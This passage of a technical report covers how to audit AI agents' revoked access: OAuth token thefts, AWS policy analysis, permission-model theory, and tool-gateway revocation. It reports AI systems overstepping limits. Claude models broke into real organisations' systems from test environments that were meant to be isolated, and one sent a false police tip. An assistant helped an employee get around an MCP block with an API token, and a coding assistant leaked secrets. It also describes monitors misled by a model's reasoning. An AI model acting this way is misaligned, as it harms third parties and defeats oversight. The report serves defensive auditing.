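In November 2025, Salesforce noticed unusual activity through applications made by Gainsight, whose software helps companies manage customer relationships. Salesforce announced on 20 November that it had revoked the applications' access and refresh tokens, according to ITPro's *Salesforce customers face second third-party incident this year with Gainsight breach*. Gainsight had earlier been a victim of the Drift thefts and confirmed this at the time, according to Security Boulevard's *Salesforce* (2025).

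TechNadu's *Salesforce Data Stolen via Third-Party Gainsight, ShinyHunters Claim Breach* reports that a criminal group called ShinyHunters said it had used secrets from the Drift intrusion to get into another 285 companies' Salesforce systems. BeyondMachines' *Salesforce revokes Gainsight application tokens after data theft campaign targeting customer Instances* treats the Drift breach as the established cause. Salesforce said only that the activity "may have enabled" access to customers' data through the Gainsight applications' connection.

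The connection is plausible because Gainsight's data was exposed in August and attackers got in through its applications three months later. The figure of 285 is less reliable because it comes from a group that was threatening to publish victims' data and had reason to exaggerate. If the group's account is true, revoking Drift's tokens on 20 August could not have prevented the November thefts, because the group used other secrets it had already collected.

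There is less evidence of later intrusions in the Vercel case. Vercel found a few more customer accounts compromised in the same incident, and a few others whose compromise appeared unrelated. It does not report that anyone used a stolen variable to break into a customer's other systems, but it might not know, because the traces would be in those systems.

### Cutting off every customer at once

Defenders of integrations can argue that these cases support their view, because the platform that issued the OAuth tokens can revoke them all at once, even when thousands of companies have connected to a product. No customer has to find its own grant or even know it exists. Copied passwords and static keys cannot be revoked centrally in this way.

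The Drift case largely supports this for Salesforce. Salesforce and Salesloft revoked the old tokens on 20 August. Toast, which makes restaurant software, discovered its exposure on 26 August, and Pantheon, a web hosting company, discovered its own on 28 August. The revocation therefore protected Toast for six days and Pantheon for eight before they could have acted themselves. Customers who used API keys had no such protection until they acted.

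But central revocation came twelve days after the first known theft and two days after the last, so it did not prevent any of the thefts from Salesforce that Google dated. Salesforce could also revoke only tokens for Salesforce, and Google had to revoke access to the mailboxes. Larsen, who co-wrote Google's report, said in a separate post that the intruder might already have taken sensitive data and that every organisation using the integration should replace its credentials. No platform could replace them for every organisation at once, because they belonged to many different services.

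Google could have cut off the Context.ai application for every user, but only once someone knew that the tokens were stolen, and Context.ai did not know until April. When Vercel published the application's ID on 19 April, it asked administrators and individual account owners to look for the application themselves, a task that central revocation is supposed to make unnecessary. SlashID reports that Google deleted "the account" after the extension left the store, which may have ended the remaining grants. But revoking the grant after the intruder had taken over the employee's account would not have removed the intruder from that account or from Vercel's systems.

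Context.ai could have revoked all its users' tokens without knowing about the theft. It was closing the product in March, so its users no longer needed them. Revoking them before shutting down the servers would also have disabled any stolen refresh tokens. Whether this would have protected Vercel depends on when the intruder first used the token. When a vendor discontinues a product, an auditor should therefore ask whether it has revoked its users' grants, then check her own organisation's Google or Salesforce records to confirm that they are gone.

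## Proving the absence of permission: Amazon's policy analysis and its limits

An access probe tests one credential, and the records at Google or Salesforce list existing grants. Neither can show that every possible request would fail. For resources on AWS, Amazon's IAM Access Analyzer comes closer. It builds a permission map from the customer's access policies and looks for anyone who would have access under them, without sending requests to the resource.

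Suppose the shop saves a nightly export of its customer table in a bucket, a storage container in Amazon's S3 service. The support agent runs on AWS under a role, an identity that a program can take on to use the permissions attached to it. The auditor wants to show that the agent has no permission to read the exports.

### Turning a policy into a formula

An AWS policy is a list of statements. Each statement allows or denies certain actions on certain resources by certain principals, which are the users, roles or accounts that make requests. A statement can also set conditions, such as the network address a request must come from. AWS refuses a request unless at least one statement allows it and none denies it.

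In 2018, Backes, Bolignano and colleagues, in *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT*, presented Zelkova, the engine behind Access Analyzer. Zelkova turns a policy into a formula with variables for the principal, the action, the resource and any conditions. The formula is true for exactly those requests that the policy allows:

*allowed* = (at least one allow statement matches) and not (at least one deny statement matches)

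The auditor writes a second formula describing the requests she wants to rule out. Zelkova passes both formulas to an SMT solver, a program that tries to find values that make a set of conditions true or to prove that none exist. If the solver finds values that satisfy both formulas, they describe a request that the policy allows and the auditor wants to rule out. If it proves there are none, the policy allows none of the requests she described.

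Instead of writing the second formula herself, she can write an ordinary AWS policy that allows everything she would accept. Zelkova then checks whether the real policy allows anything beyond that.

Backes and colleagues give the example of a university that wants students to read an exam, and teaching assistants to read both the exam and its answers. One policy lets everyone read the whole course folder but denies students the answers. Testing it with a student account and an assistant account would show that only the assistant can open the answers, as the university wants. But the policy also lets anyone else in the world read them, because the denial applies only to students. The solver can find this mistake because its search includes principals who are neither students nor assistants.

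Some mistakes are hard to see even in a short policy. In another example, a message queue should accept messages from only one source. If the policy's author adds the prefix "ForAllValues" to the condition, AWS checks the source only when the request includes one. A request without a source then passes, so anyone can send messages to the queue.

### Why one answer covers every request

If the files in the bucket have names of ten lower-case letters, there are about 141 trillion possible names. At four probes a second, the auditor would need more than a million years to try them all, and that would cover only one action by one role from one network address.

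If the agent's policy allows it to read only files whose names begin with "product-photos/", and the auditor's formula concerns only names that begin with "customer-exports/", no name can satisfy both. The solver proves this without checking names one by one, so the proof covers every file in the exports folder, including files that the shop hasn't created yet.

According to Backes and colleagues, some AWS customers tried to list all possible requests and quickly found it intractable. Others searched their policies for suspicious patterns, such as a wildcard in place of a principal, but a pattern search can't fully account for how statements and conditions combine.

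Wildcards make the solver's problem PSPACE-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Real policies are usually much easier. In a random sample of one million questions, Zelkova answered 99% within 160 milliseconds. It runs several solvers at once and takes the first answer. If they all run out of time, or the policy contains something Zelkova can't handle, it returns "unknown", which an auditor must not record as "no access".

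### Requests that involve several policies

A request often involves more than one policy. The agent's role has its own, the bucket may have another, and the shop's AWS organisation may impose limits on both. *Modeling the AWS Authorization Engine* (Barnett, D'Antoni and colleagues, 2025) shows that checking each policy separately and combining the answers can give the wrong result.

In their example, a role called Ace in account 111 wants to read a bucket in account 222.

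| Bucket's policy | Ace's own policy | AWS's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Allows account 111 | None | Refused |
| None | Allows reading the bucket | Refused |
| Allows account 111 | Allows reading the bucket | Allowed |

In the last case, the bucket's owner trusts account 111, whose administrator has passed the permission on to Ace. But the bucket's policy doesn't mention Ace. If Zelkova checks that policy alone, it finds no permission for Ace, just as in the case where AWS refuses the request. A tool that required both policies to allow Ace would therefore report no access when Ace could read the bucket, the worst mistake it could make for an auditor. Barnett and colleagues avoid this by checking the bucket's policy twice, once with Ace as the principal and once with account 111.

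They tested their model against the software that makes AWS's real decisions, using about 1,500 cases covering different combinations of policy types and outcomes. The two agreed in every case. They also wrote a program that followed AWS's public documentation, and it missed two unusual cases, so AWS changed the documentation. They assumed, without testing it, that Zelkova handles individual policies correctly. The decision software is closed source, so outsiders can't compare its code with the model.

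A customer who builds a similar tool has to rely on the documentation and on how the live service behaves. *How Stedi Uses Automated Reasoning for Access Control Policy Verification* (Jeon, Conijn and Tcholakov, 2023) describes one that the software company Stedi built to prove that its employees cannot access customers' data. The customer also has to update the tool when AWS changes its rules. For example, AWS roles used to trust themselves implicitly, and a model that still used that rule could report access that AWS now refuses.

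### Reading the results of Access Analyzer

Two of Access Analyzer's functions are useful for checking whether an agent has lost its permissions. External analysis looks for principals outside the customer's account or organisation that can reach a resource. Internal analysis does the same for the customer's own users and roles. It launched in June 2025, covering S3 and two database services, DynamoDB and RDS (AWS, 2025). Other functions look for unused permissions, check new policies, and draft policies from logs of a program's activity.

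AWS's *IAM Access Analyzer findings* describes external and internal analysis together as covering "all possible access to a particular resource". Barnett and colleagues write more precisely that Amazon uses their tool to find all the ways that AWS policies could grant access to its most sensitive data. The auditor should likewise read AWS's claim as covering only the access that AWS policies could grant.

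Even within that limit, she can misread an empty or incomplete list of findings.

| What she sees | Why the agent may still have permission |
|---|---|
| No external findings | External analysis treats everyone in the chosen account or organisation as trusted, so it doesn't report the shop's own agent |
| No internal findings | Nobody selected this bucket for monitoring, or someone changed a policy after the last daily scan |
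| Only archived findings | Someone accepted the agent's access while it was still in use |
| An error finding | The analysis did not finish |

External analysis also covers only the AWS region where the customer has switched it on. Internal analysis doesn't work for organisations with more than 70,000 users and roles. AWS's *IAM Access Analyzer error findings* explains that if more than 3,000 principals can reach a resource, the customer gets an error instead of the usual findings. The shop's auditor might therefore see no finding for the support agent because too many identities have access to the resource.

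After a policy change, external analysis normally takes up to about 30 minutes to update its findings, and sometimes up to 24 hours. An auditor who looks five minutes after a revocation may therefore see a result based on the old policy. Each finding includes the time of the analysis, so she can compare it with the time of the change.

A finding doesn't prove that the access would work, either. AWS's *Understand how IAM Access Analyzer findings work* says that external analysis doesn't check logs to see whether anyone has used the access, and that it reports a finding when it can't fully determine whether a policy allows access. A completed analysis that finds no permission covers every request in its model, but a finding may be a false alarm. A successful probe shows that the access works, so she can probe the findings to see which are real.

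### A second role

Suppose the support agent's role may read product photographs and may take on a second role, which the shop created for its reporting software. The second role may read the customer exports. In simplified form, the two policies and the auditor's question are:

- Support role: principal = support-agent, and either (action = read, and the file begins with "product-photos/") or (action = take on a role, and the role = report-writer).
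- Report role: principal = report-writer, and action = read, and the file begins with "customer-exports/".
- Forbidden: principal = support-agent, and action = read, and the file begins with "customer-exports/".

No request matches both the support role's policy and the forbidden formula. The action must be "read", so the part about taking on a role can't apply, and no file name begins with both prefixes. No request under the report role's policy matches the formula either, because its principal would have to be both "support-agent" and "report-writer", so the solver correctly returns "no access".

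The agent can still read the exports in two steps. It asks AWS to let it take on the report role and gets temporary credentials, then uses them to request an export. AWS treats the principal of that request as "report-writer", so the forbidden formula, which covers only "support-agent", doesn't apply. Denying access to the exports in the support role's policy wouldn't help, because the denial wouldn't apply to requests made under the report role.

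To find this path, the auditor has to include role-taking in the model. She keeps a set of identities that the agent can use, which at first contains only "support-agent". She uses the solver to find which roles any identity in the set may take on, adds them to the set, and repeats this until a round adds no new roles. With *n* roles in the shop's account, this takes at most *n* rounds, since every round except the last adds at least one role. Here the first round adds "report-writer" and the second adds nothing.

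She then changes the forbidden formula to cover any principal in the set. This time the solver finds a match, with principal = report-writer, action = read and file = "customer-exports/2026-03-06.csv".

The administrator can close the path by removing the support agent from the report role's trust policy, which lists who may take on that role. But if the agent took on the role at 16:55 and received credentials that last an hour, removing it from the trust policy at 17:00 doesn't cancel them. An analysis at 17:01 that starts only with "support-agent" would return "no access" even though the agent could still read the exports. The auditor should therefore start with every identity for which the agent holds unexpired credentials.

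AWS's description of internal analysis mentions access that a principal gains from its own policy combined with the resource's policy, but not access that it gains by taking on other roles, so the auditor shouldn't assume that the tool follows such chains. The report role should appear in the bucket's findings, and the auditor can work backwards by reading its trust policy and then the trust policies of any roles listed in it. Some products automate this. Veza's *Assumed roles* explains how the company's access-mapping software uses roles' permissions and trust policies to show which roles can take on which others.

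### Paths that no policy records

The support agent can also get customer data without using any AWS permission to read the exports. It can log in to the database with the password in the configuration file, and AWS's policy engine does not evaluate that login. It can also ask the reporting agent for a customer's address. AWS permits the request from the report role, and the reporting agent then sends the address to the support agent in a message.

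For this reason, Surapani and colleagues suggest keeping two graphs. One records who holds authority and who passed it to whom, and the other records where information comes from and where it can go. The reporting agent's reply appears only in the second graph. Access Analyzer's findings help with the first, so even a perfect result wouldn't rule out the reply.

TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets'* describes two cases that the security company NordLayer observed with its monitoring product. In one, an employee wanted an AI assistant to fetch pages from Confluence, the company's internal documentation site, but the assistant's MCP connection appeared to block access. The employee asked whether creating an API token would get around this, and the assistant confirmed that it worked.

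An auditor who examined only the MCP connection would have concluded that the assistant could not reach those pages. A better audit would have started from Confluence and listed every account that could read them. That list would presumably have included the employee's account, since a token normally has no more access than the account that created it. The auditor could then have checked which of those accounts could create tokens, and whether their owners could pass those tokens to an assistant.

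In the other case, an engineer asked a coding assistant to review changes to a program. The project's instructions directed the assistant to a configuration file for one access token. The file also contained production passwords and credentials for two other systems, including one for human resources. The assistant read the whole file in ten sessions over three weeks and sent the contents to an outside AI service each time. When it later worked on a copy of the project without that file, it retrieved all the computer's environment variables instead, which exposed more passwords. A permission map based on what the assistant needed for the job would have contained only the one token.

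TechRadar doesn't name the companies, and NordLayer benefits from showing what its product can find. But neither case depends on an unusual technique, and an auditor could look for both problems in her own organisation.

She can add such paths to the permission map by hand. For the shop, she would draw one link from the support agent to the configuration file, another from the file to the database account whose password it contains, and another from the support agent to the reporting agent. The map would then show a path to the customer data. But she first has to find each link by other means, and she may miss some, as Cloudflare missed some credentials.

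A proof about network routes can rule out some unknown links. Backes's *Reachability analysis for AWS based networks* describes Tiros, a tool that translates a virtual network's settings into logic and uses automated reasoning to check them. If such a tool proves that there is no network route from the agent's machine to the database, the agent can't log in directly from there with any password, including one that nobody has found. The agent could still ask the reporting agent, or use the password from another machine.

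### Searching a graph instead of solving a formula

Many security teams map permissions with graph tools such as BloodHound, which collects accounts, groups and permissions from Microsoft's directory services and draws them as points joined by arrows. An arrow might mean that one account can reset another's password. The tool then searches for a chain of arrows from an ordinary account to a powerful one.

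A solver can handle wildcards, network addresses and exceptions precisely, and it covers every request that its formulas describe. It finds a chain of several steps only if someone has included those steps in the formulas, as the auditor did with role-taking. A graph tool finds long chains easily because it works by following arrows, but someone has to decide beforehand when a permission counts as an arrow. If the program that collects the data misreads a condition, the graph may omit a real path or include one that doesn't work.

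An auditor can therefore use a solver to work out each arrow and a graph search to connect them. If the search finds no path, she has proved that the mapped arrows don't form one.

### Whether an agent could regain access later

The analysis so far assumes that the policies stay fixed. The auditor may also want to know whether a sequence of later changes could give the agent access again. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976) proved in *Protection in Operating Systems* that no method can answer this question for every system.

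Their model is a table with a row for each subject, such as a running program, and a column for each object, such as a file. Each cell lists the subject's rights over the object. The system also has commands that check whether certain rights are present and, if so, can add or remove rights and create or destroy subjects and objects. For example, one command might let the owner of a file give another program the right to read it.

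A right leaks when a command adds it to a cell that didn't contain it. The starting table is safe for that right if no sequence of commands can make it leak. In most systems an administrator can grant any right, which would make every table unsafe, so Harrison and colleagues recommend removing trusted subjects from the table before checking whether it is safe. The shop would remove its administrators and check what the agents could do by themselves.

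The model can also represent indirect access. One of its example commands lets a subject read a file through another subject by giving the first subject the right to read for a moment and then removing that right. This counts as a leak, although an auditor who compared the table before and after the command would find no difference.

The proof relies on Turing machines, which are simple imaginary computers. A Turing machine has a tape divided into cells, each containing a symbol. A head moves along the tape, and at each step the machine's current state and the symbol under the head determine what it writes, which way it moves and which state comes next. No method can determine, for every such machine, whether it will ever reach its final state. Harrison and colleagues show how to build a system of permissions that behaves exactly like any given machine:

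1. Each cell of the tape becomes a subject. Each subject owns the next one, which keeps the cells in order.
2. The symbol in a cell becomes a right that the subject holds over itself. The machine's current state becomes another such right, held by the subject under the head.
3. Each of the machine's rules becomes a command. Suppose that in state *q*, reading *X*, the machine writes *Y*, moves left and enters state *p*. The command checks that a subject holds *q* and *X*, replaces them with *Y*, and gives *p* to the subject on its left.
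4. When the machine moves past the last cell it has used, the command creates a new subject.

At most one command can run at any time, so the table goes through the same steps as the machine. The final state is also represented by a right, which leaks if and only if the machine reaches that state. A method that could decide whether a given right would ever leak in any system could therefore also decide whether any Turing machine would reach its final state, and no method can do that.

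Harrison and colleagues also show that a single system can have this problem, and that no method then works for all its possible starting tables. But the result doesn't rule out proving that a particular system is safe in a particular state. They wrote that it shouldn't discourage people who verify operating systems, who would have to work on restricted or individual cases.

The proof needs an unlimited number of new subjects because the tape has no end. If no command creates subjects or objects, the number of possible tables is finite, and a program could in principle examine every table that the commands can produce. But with only three kinds of right, ten subjects and twenty objects, the table has 600 places where a right may be present or absent, which gives about 4 × 10^180 possible tables. Harrison and colleagues prove that the question is PSPACE-complete when commands cannot create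 anything.

The general question remains undecidable even for systems in which rights can never be removed, according to *The Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Model*, a Purdue University lecture.

Access Analyzer avoids this difficulty by examining the policies at one moment. No commands run, nobody creates new roles, and the solver only has to decide whether one set of formulas has a solution. The auditor's search through roles is also finite, because the agent can switch identities but the list of roles and the rules for assuming them stay the same.

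### The take-grant model

Security can be decided quickly even in some systems that allow unlimited creation. Jones, Lipton and Snyder (1976) studied one with a few fixed rules, now known as the take-grant model, in *A Linear time algorithm for deciding security*. They observed that simple-looking protection rules can interact in extremely complex ways, so informal arguments about them often overlook something an attacker can use.

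The model is a graph whose arrows show who holds which rights over what. "Take" lets a subject copy any right held by another account. "Grant" lets a subject give any right it holds to another account. Subjects can also create new accounts and remove rights.

Suppose the reporting agent may read the customer exports and has the take right over the support agent. This looks harmless, because the agent with more access can copy rights from the one with less. But if both agents cooperate, the right to read can move in the other direction:

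1. The support agent creates a new account, over which it has both take and grant.
2. The reporting agent uses its take right over the support agent to copy the grant right over the new account.
3. The reporting agent gives the new account its own right to read the exports.
4. The support agent takes that right from the new account.

More generally, if every point in the graph is an active subject willing to cooperate, a right can spread along any chain of take and grant arrows, whichever way they point. To find out whether the support agent could ever get the right to read, the auditor only has to check whether such a chain connects it to someone who has that right. This check takes time proportional to the size of the graph. Lipton and Snyder (1977) developed this kind of analysis further in *A linear time algorithm for deciding subject security*.

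The general model of Harrison and colleagues lets a system's designer write any commands, including a set that can imitate a computer. Take-grant instead uses the same few rules for every system, and an auditor can work out in advance everything those rules make possible.

AWS policies include conditions, denials and organisation-wide limits that the take-grant model doesn't have, so the shop can't apply the fast method directly to its AWS account. But the example still shows that if two agents can write to the same place and copy what they find there, the direction of the arrow between them on a permission map may offer no protection.

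### Checking each change before it takes effect

If the shop can check each change before applying it, it doesn't have to predict every future sequence of changes. It first writes a boundary policy that allows everything except what the support agent must not do, under any identity the agent can use. If the current policies stay within this boundary, and the shop accepts only changes that keep them within it, the policies will never allow the forbidden request.

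AWS sells a version of this check and suggests that companies add it to their automated software release process. Customers can check whether a new version of a policy allows anything the existing version doesn't, or whether it allows specific actions they consider critical. Comparing a policy with its existing version is weaker than checking it against a fixed boundary, because a policy that was already too broad will pass.

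The check should also cover all the relevant policies together, because a harmless-looking change to the report role's trust policy could open a path to the exports even though neither role's permissions have changed. Barnett and colleagues describe an internal Amazon tool that tests proposed changes to organisation-wide policies in combination with the policies of individual users and roles. It checks that the change won't allow anything that should stay forbidden and won't block anything Amazon's applications need.

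The method fails if someone can change a policy without going through the check. An agent with permission to edit policies could do this, and one that can create roles might give a new role the access its own role lacks. The auditor can also use the solver to look for such agents, because AWS policies also control who can edit policies and create roles.

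## Anthropic's evaluations: an isolation claim that nobody had tested

Isolating an agent's machine from the network stops the agent from using that machine to log in elsewhere with leftover passwords, even if nobody has found those passwords. But someone has to check that the isolation works. In 2026 Anthropic ran security tests on its Claude models in environments it believed were isolated. Some of the environments had a working internet connection, and for months neither Anthropic nor the company that built the environments knew.

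### The claim and its discovery

Each test was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model must break into a practice machine and find a hidden piece of information. Irregular, a company that builds such exercises for AI developers, supplied the environments. In the prompt, Anthropic told the model that it was in a simulation and had no internet access. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes the error to a misunderstanding between the two companies.

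A prompt is text for the model to read and has no effect on the network. An auditor who had asked in June whether the machines were isolated would have found a written statement that they were and two companies that believed it, each of which might have been relying on the other.

In July, Anthropic reported three incidents, the earliest from April. In each, a model reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. Anthropic began looking for such cases after OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. On 23 July, Anthropic started reviewing transcripts, the records of what a model wrote, what it did and what the machines sent back. It found signs of internet access that day and stopped all its cyber evaluations. It had identified the three incidents by 24 July, and it notified Irregular and the three organisations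 on 27 July. The two organisations that it could reach had not detected anything.

The claim had been false for longer than Anthropic realised in July. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026), published in September, adds an incident from January, bringing the total to four incidents in seven runs. The July review had missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Staff found them in August while gathering material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models.

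METR has agreed to investigate all four, initially for eight weeks, with access to further transcripts and to Anthropic's employees. METR published a report on Anthropic on 5 November, but it concerns the company's use of AI in its own research and is separate from this investigation, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

Irregular's public account leaves the extent of the problem unclear. The company said "a few interactions" had internet access by mistake, according to CyberScoop. The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* points out that Irregular did not say how many incidents there were in total, although OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had each reported models reaching the internet during Irregular's tests. Google's Gemini test, described earlier, also had an unintended connection.

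Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* acknowledges that the company also wrongly believed the fictional business in one exercise had an invented name. The name matched a real domain, which the company could have checked in a minute. The coincidence would have been harmless in an isolated environment, but the connection was open, and a model mistook the real company for its target.

### Six runs out of 141,006

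The July review covered 141,006 runs in which Anthropic thought Claude could have obtained internet access. It found incidents in six, or about one in 23,500, which could suggest that open connections were extremely rare. But to count as an incident, a run needed more than an open connection. The model also had to use it to get into a real organisation's systems, and the review had to recognise what had happened. On average:

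*incidents found* = *N* × *c* × *u* × *d*

Here *N* is the number of runs, *c* is the share with an open connection, *u* is the share of connected runs in which the model uses the connection to break in somewhere, and *d* is the share of break-ins that the review detects. Anthropic reports *N* and the result, but not *c*, *u* or *d*. If the review detected every break-in, six incidents could come from 60 connected runs with a 10% break-in rate or from 6,000 with a 0.1% rate.

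There are good reasons to think that *u* was low. A model that has read that there is no connection has little reason to try one, and if it doesn't try, the transcript won't show that the connection is open. In the January incident and those from April onwards, several models looked elsewhere only after the exercise had gone wrong. One model turned to the internet when its target machine shut down automatically after 24 hours. In another run, the model spent about 1,800 actions on its intended target before it came across the real company. If it had solved the exercise at action 1,700, a reviewer would have seen nothing unusual, although the connection would have been open throughout.

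A later experiment shows how much *u* can vary. Anthropic deliberately weakened the isolation around six models and found that they misused outside resources in 0.6% to 25.8% of scenarios, according to Exame's *A Anthropic tentou fazer o Claude quebrar as regras* (2026). Suppose an auditor wants to infer from a model's behaviour that a path is closed, with at most a 5% chance of seeing no misuse if it is open. If those rates applied to each run independently, she would need 11 clean runs with the model that misused resources most often and 498 with the one that did so least often, because a clean run is weaker evidence of a closed path when the model rarely misuses open ones.

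The ratio also depends on how widely Anthropic searched. After finding the fourth incident, it scanned about 481 million transcripts, including many from tests unrelated to security. It found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity. Counting all those transcripts lowers the ratio to seven runs in 481 million, or about one in 69 million, but the wider search didn't make any machine better isolated.

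The count leaves out some isolation failures. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a check of Anthropic's internal evaluations, which found various configuration errors that models had used without compromising any outside system. METR's scan of its own evaluations has a similar limitation. METR (2026) reported no evidence so far that agents had hacked third parties, but some of its environments could still have had open connections.

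To find out how many environments were connected, an auditor should therefore count configurations instead of incidents. Four of the original six runs were repeats of one exercise, and all four had a confirmed connection. If every copy of that exercise used the same network settings, the other copies were connected too, including any in which the model never looked beyond its target.

### Testing the connection before a run

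Three checks could have exposed the problem.

| Check | What it would have shown | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Connection test from inside, before the run | An open path, before any model could use it | Paths from machines that the tester left out, and paths that open later |
| Network logs during the run | Traffic to outside addresses, whatever the model believed | An open path that carried no traffic |
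| Transcript review after the run | Which outside systems the model reached and what it did there | An open path that the model didn't use, and runs outside the review |

The connection test is the only one that works even when nothing is using the path. The auditor sets up a server on the internet and sends it a request from inside the environment, containing a new random number. If the number appears in the server's log, the environment is connected. If it doesn't, she sends the same request from a machine known to be online, to check that the test works, and then tries other kinds of network traffic from the environment.

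The random number matters because these exercises imitate real networks, and a simulated internet can return a convincing web page but can't deliver the auditor's number to a server outside. One of Anthropic's research models reasoned at length about whether the internet it had reached was real, and wrongly concluded it was a sealed replica. When Anthropic replayed that part of the run, the model reached the same conclusion 75% of the time.

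The auditor also has to choose where to send the request from. In the incident with the shared company name, the model's own environment had direct internet access, so one test from there would have been enough. The research model reached the internet through its target machines, so a test from its own machine could have failed, and the auditor might have recorded that there was no access. Since the model was meant to take over a target, she should have counted the targets among the things it could obtain and tested from them too. In a third incident, the model reached the internet using credentials it found inside the exercise, so she would also have to try any credentials in the environment.

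Anthropic says that carefully validating all internet access paths before the evaluations could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely. It now asks its partners to verify the configuration before every evaluation. The environment may still connect to the service that runs the model, so the claim to test is that it can reach nothing outside except that service.

A successful test covers only the moment when she runs it, and the models in these incidents worked for 10 to 34 hours. She can repeat the test during the run, but it still won't find a path that an agent could create by exploiting an unknown flaw. Anthropic therefore also wants partners to have the model try to escape beforehand, under close supervision and without internet access, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. A model might otherwise never look for a way out, but this exercise reveals only what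 that model can find in the time available. A clean result also needs rechecking after every repair. In July 2026, OpenAI revoked credentials and blocked the routes it knew about, but its agents regained access by another route within days.

### Watching the network during a run

An isolated environment should send no traffic to the internet beyond the permitted connection, so one unexpected entry in the network log is enough to disprove the claim that it is isolated. An auditor can check the log without interpreting the model's actions. She may even find a connection that the model didn't initiate, because ordinary software often contacts outside servers to check the time or look for updates.

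The log has to come from the boundary between the environment and the internet. If she recorded only the traffic leaving the model's own machine, she could see a connection to a target and miss the target's onward connection to the internet. An empty log also doesn't rule out a path that existed but was never used.

Anthropic writes that both companies could have reviewed transcripts or network logs more thoroughly, which suggests that some of the evidence was available before July. Monitoring the logs in real time would have helped even more. An alarm at the first outside connection in January could have stopped that run before the model got into anyone's systems, and led to a repair before the later incidents.

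### What a transcript can prove

A transcript can prove that a connection existed if it contains a response that could only have come from the internet. It also shows what the model did, which a connection test can't. But it has to be read, and Anthropic generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts after its evaluations. If it had reviewed a random 5% of them, the chance of including at least one of the seven runs would have been about 30%, and the reviewer would still have had to recognise the problem.

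The model's own comments can make that harder. In the incident involving Claude Mythos 5, the model repeatedly described the internet as simulated and clearly identified evidence as real in about 1% of its actions. Anthropic later showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each response from that run on its own, and they judged 79% of the responses to be from real systems. An auditor trying to establish whether the machine was connected should therefore give more weight to the responses than to the model's comments on them.

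Automated reviewers can make the same mistake as the model. When Anthropic tested one of its monitors on the Mythos 5 transcript, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions, because the model's reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about 50%. But removing the reasoning doesn't always help. In the research model's transcript, the monitor detected the harm only because the model had written about it. It is safer to review each transcript twice, once with the reasoning and once without.

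In July, Anthropic wrote that the models had attacked real systems because they believed the systems were part of the exercise. In September, it said it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude said. It now thinks the models' reasoning was biased towards continuing the task.

A model's good behaviour in one transcript is weak evidence too. The research model stopped when it recognised a real company, and in July Anthropic cited this as an encouraging sign. When Anthropic replayed the run from that point, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. If a company argues that an open connection is acceptable because its agent stopped last time, the auditor should ask how often the agent stops in repeated tests.

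Transcript review can also be slow. On 18 July, a Claude model with permitted internet access sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police during an evaluation. Anthropic discovered it more than ten weeks later, on 28 September, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*.

### Instructions instead of assurances

Anthropic now asks evaluators to replace statements such as "You do not have internet access" with instructions such as "You should not access the internet". If a misconfigured network leaves a connection open, the instruction still applies, but the statement is false and may lead a model to treat a real system as a simulated one.

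A better prompt may also make an open connection harder to discover from transcripts, because a model that follows the prompt won't try the connection. In Anthropic's experiment with weakened isolation, stating the rules explicitly reduced attempts to get past them. The connection test is therefore more necessary when the prompt is better.

The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* reports that in October Anthropic cut off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it can establish that its safeguards and monitoring are reliable. An auditor could test the cutoff by sending a request to an outside server from every machine that a model can use and checking whether any arrive.

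## An experiment on revoking an agent's tools

Anthropic's cutoff has to work on every machine that a model can use. Likewise, when several servers sit between an agent and its tools, revoking the agent's permission requires every server to stop accepting its calls. Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, built such a system and deliberately broke it. According to the delivery records, the revocation had succeeded, but half of the servers still let calls create files and database rows.

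Suppose the online shop has replaced its single MCP server with eight tool gateways, servers that decide whether to allow each call from an agent to a tool. To avoid asking the issuer about every call, each gateway keeps its own copy of the support agent's permissions. When the administrator revokes the agent's permission, the issuer sends a signed notice to two receivers through the Shared Signals Framework. Each receiver must then pass the notice to four of the gateways. Liu and colleagues tested this arrangement.

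### Six stages of a revocation

They divide a revocation into six stages, numbered from zero.

| Stage | What has happened | What may still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| C0, issued | The issuer has recorded the revocation | The notice may never leave the issuer |
| C1, queued | The issuer's software has saved a signed notice for sending | The notice may not arrive |
| C2, acknowledged | A receiver has confirmed that the notice arrived | The receiver may lose it |
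| C3, stored | The receiver has verified the notice and saved it | The notice may not reach the gateways |
| C4, enforced | Every gateway has saved an order to refuse the agent and returned a receipt | A call may still get through |
| C5, effects prevented | No effect, such as a new file or database row, has come through any of these gateways during a stated period | An effect may occur later or by another route |

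Let *e* stand for one delegation, in which an issuer allows an agent to use a tool, within certain limits and until a certain time. *G*(*e*) is the set of gateways that may accept this delegation, and *W* is the period of observation after the revocation. The revocation is complete under this condition:

*Complete*(*e*, *W*) = C0(*e*) and, for every gateway *g* in *G*(*e*), both C4(*g*, *e*) and C5(*g*, *e*, *W*)

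The condition omits C1, C2 and C3 because they only record the progress of the notice's delivery. How the notice arrived doesn't matter once every gateway refuses the agent. The agent can still get through if any gateway accepts its calls, even when the notice was delivered to that gateway's receiver.

C5 would be easy to satisfy if nobody used the gateways during the observation period, so Liu and colleagues also specify a list of calls in advance. Their monitoring program reports completion only when the period has ended, every gateway has returned a receipt, and the program has a result for every call on the list. Nobody can change the list of gateways or calls afterwards, for example to drop a gateway that didn't respond. If any call succeeds, the program reports a violation, and a later receipt doesn't cancel it.

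### What an acknowledgement confirms

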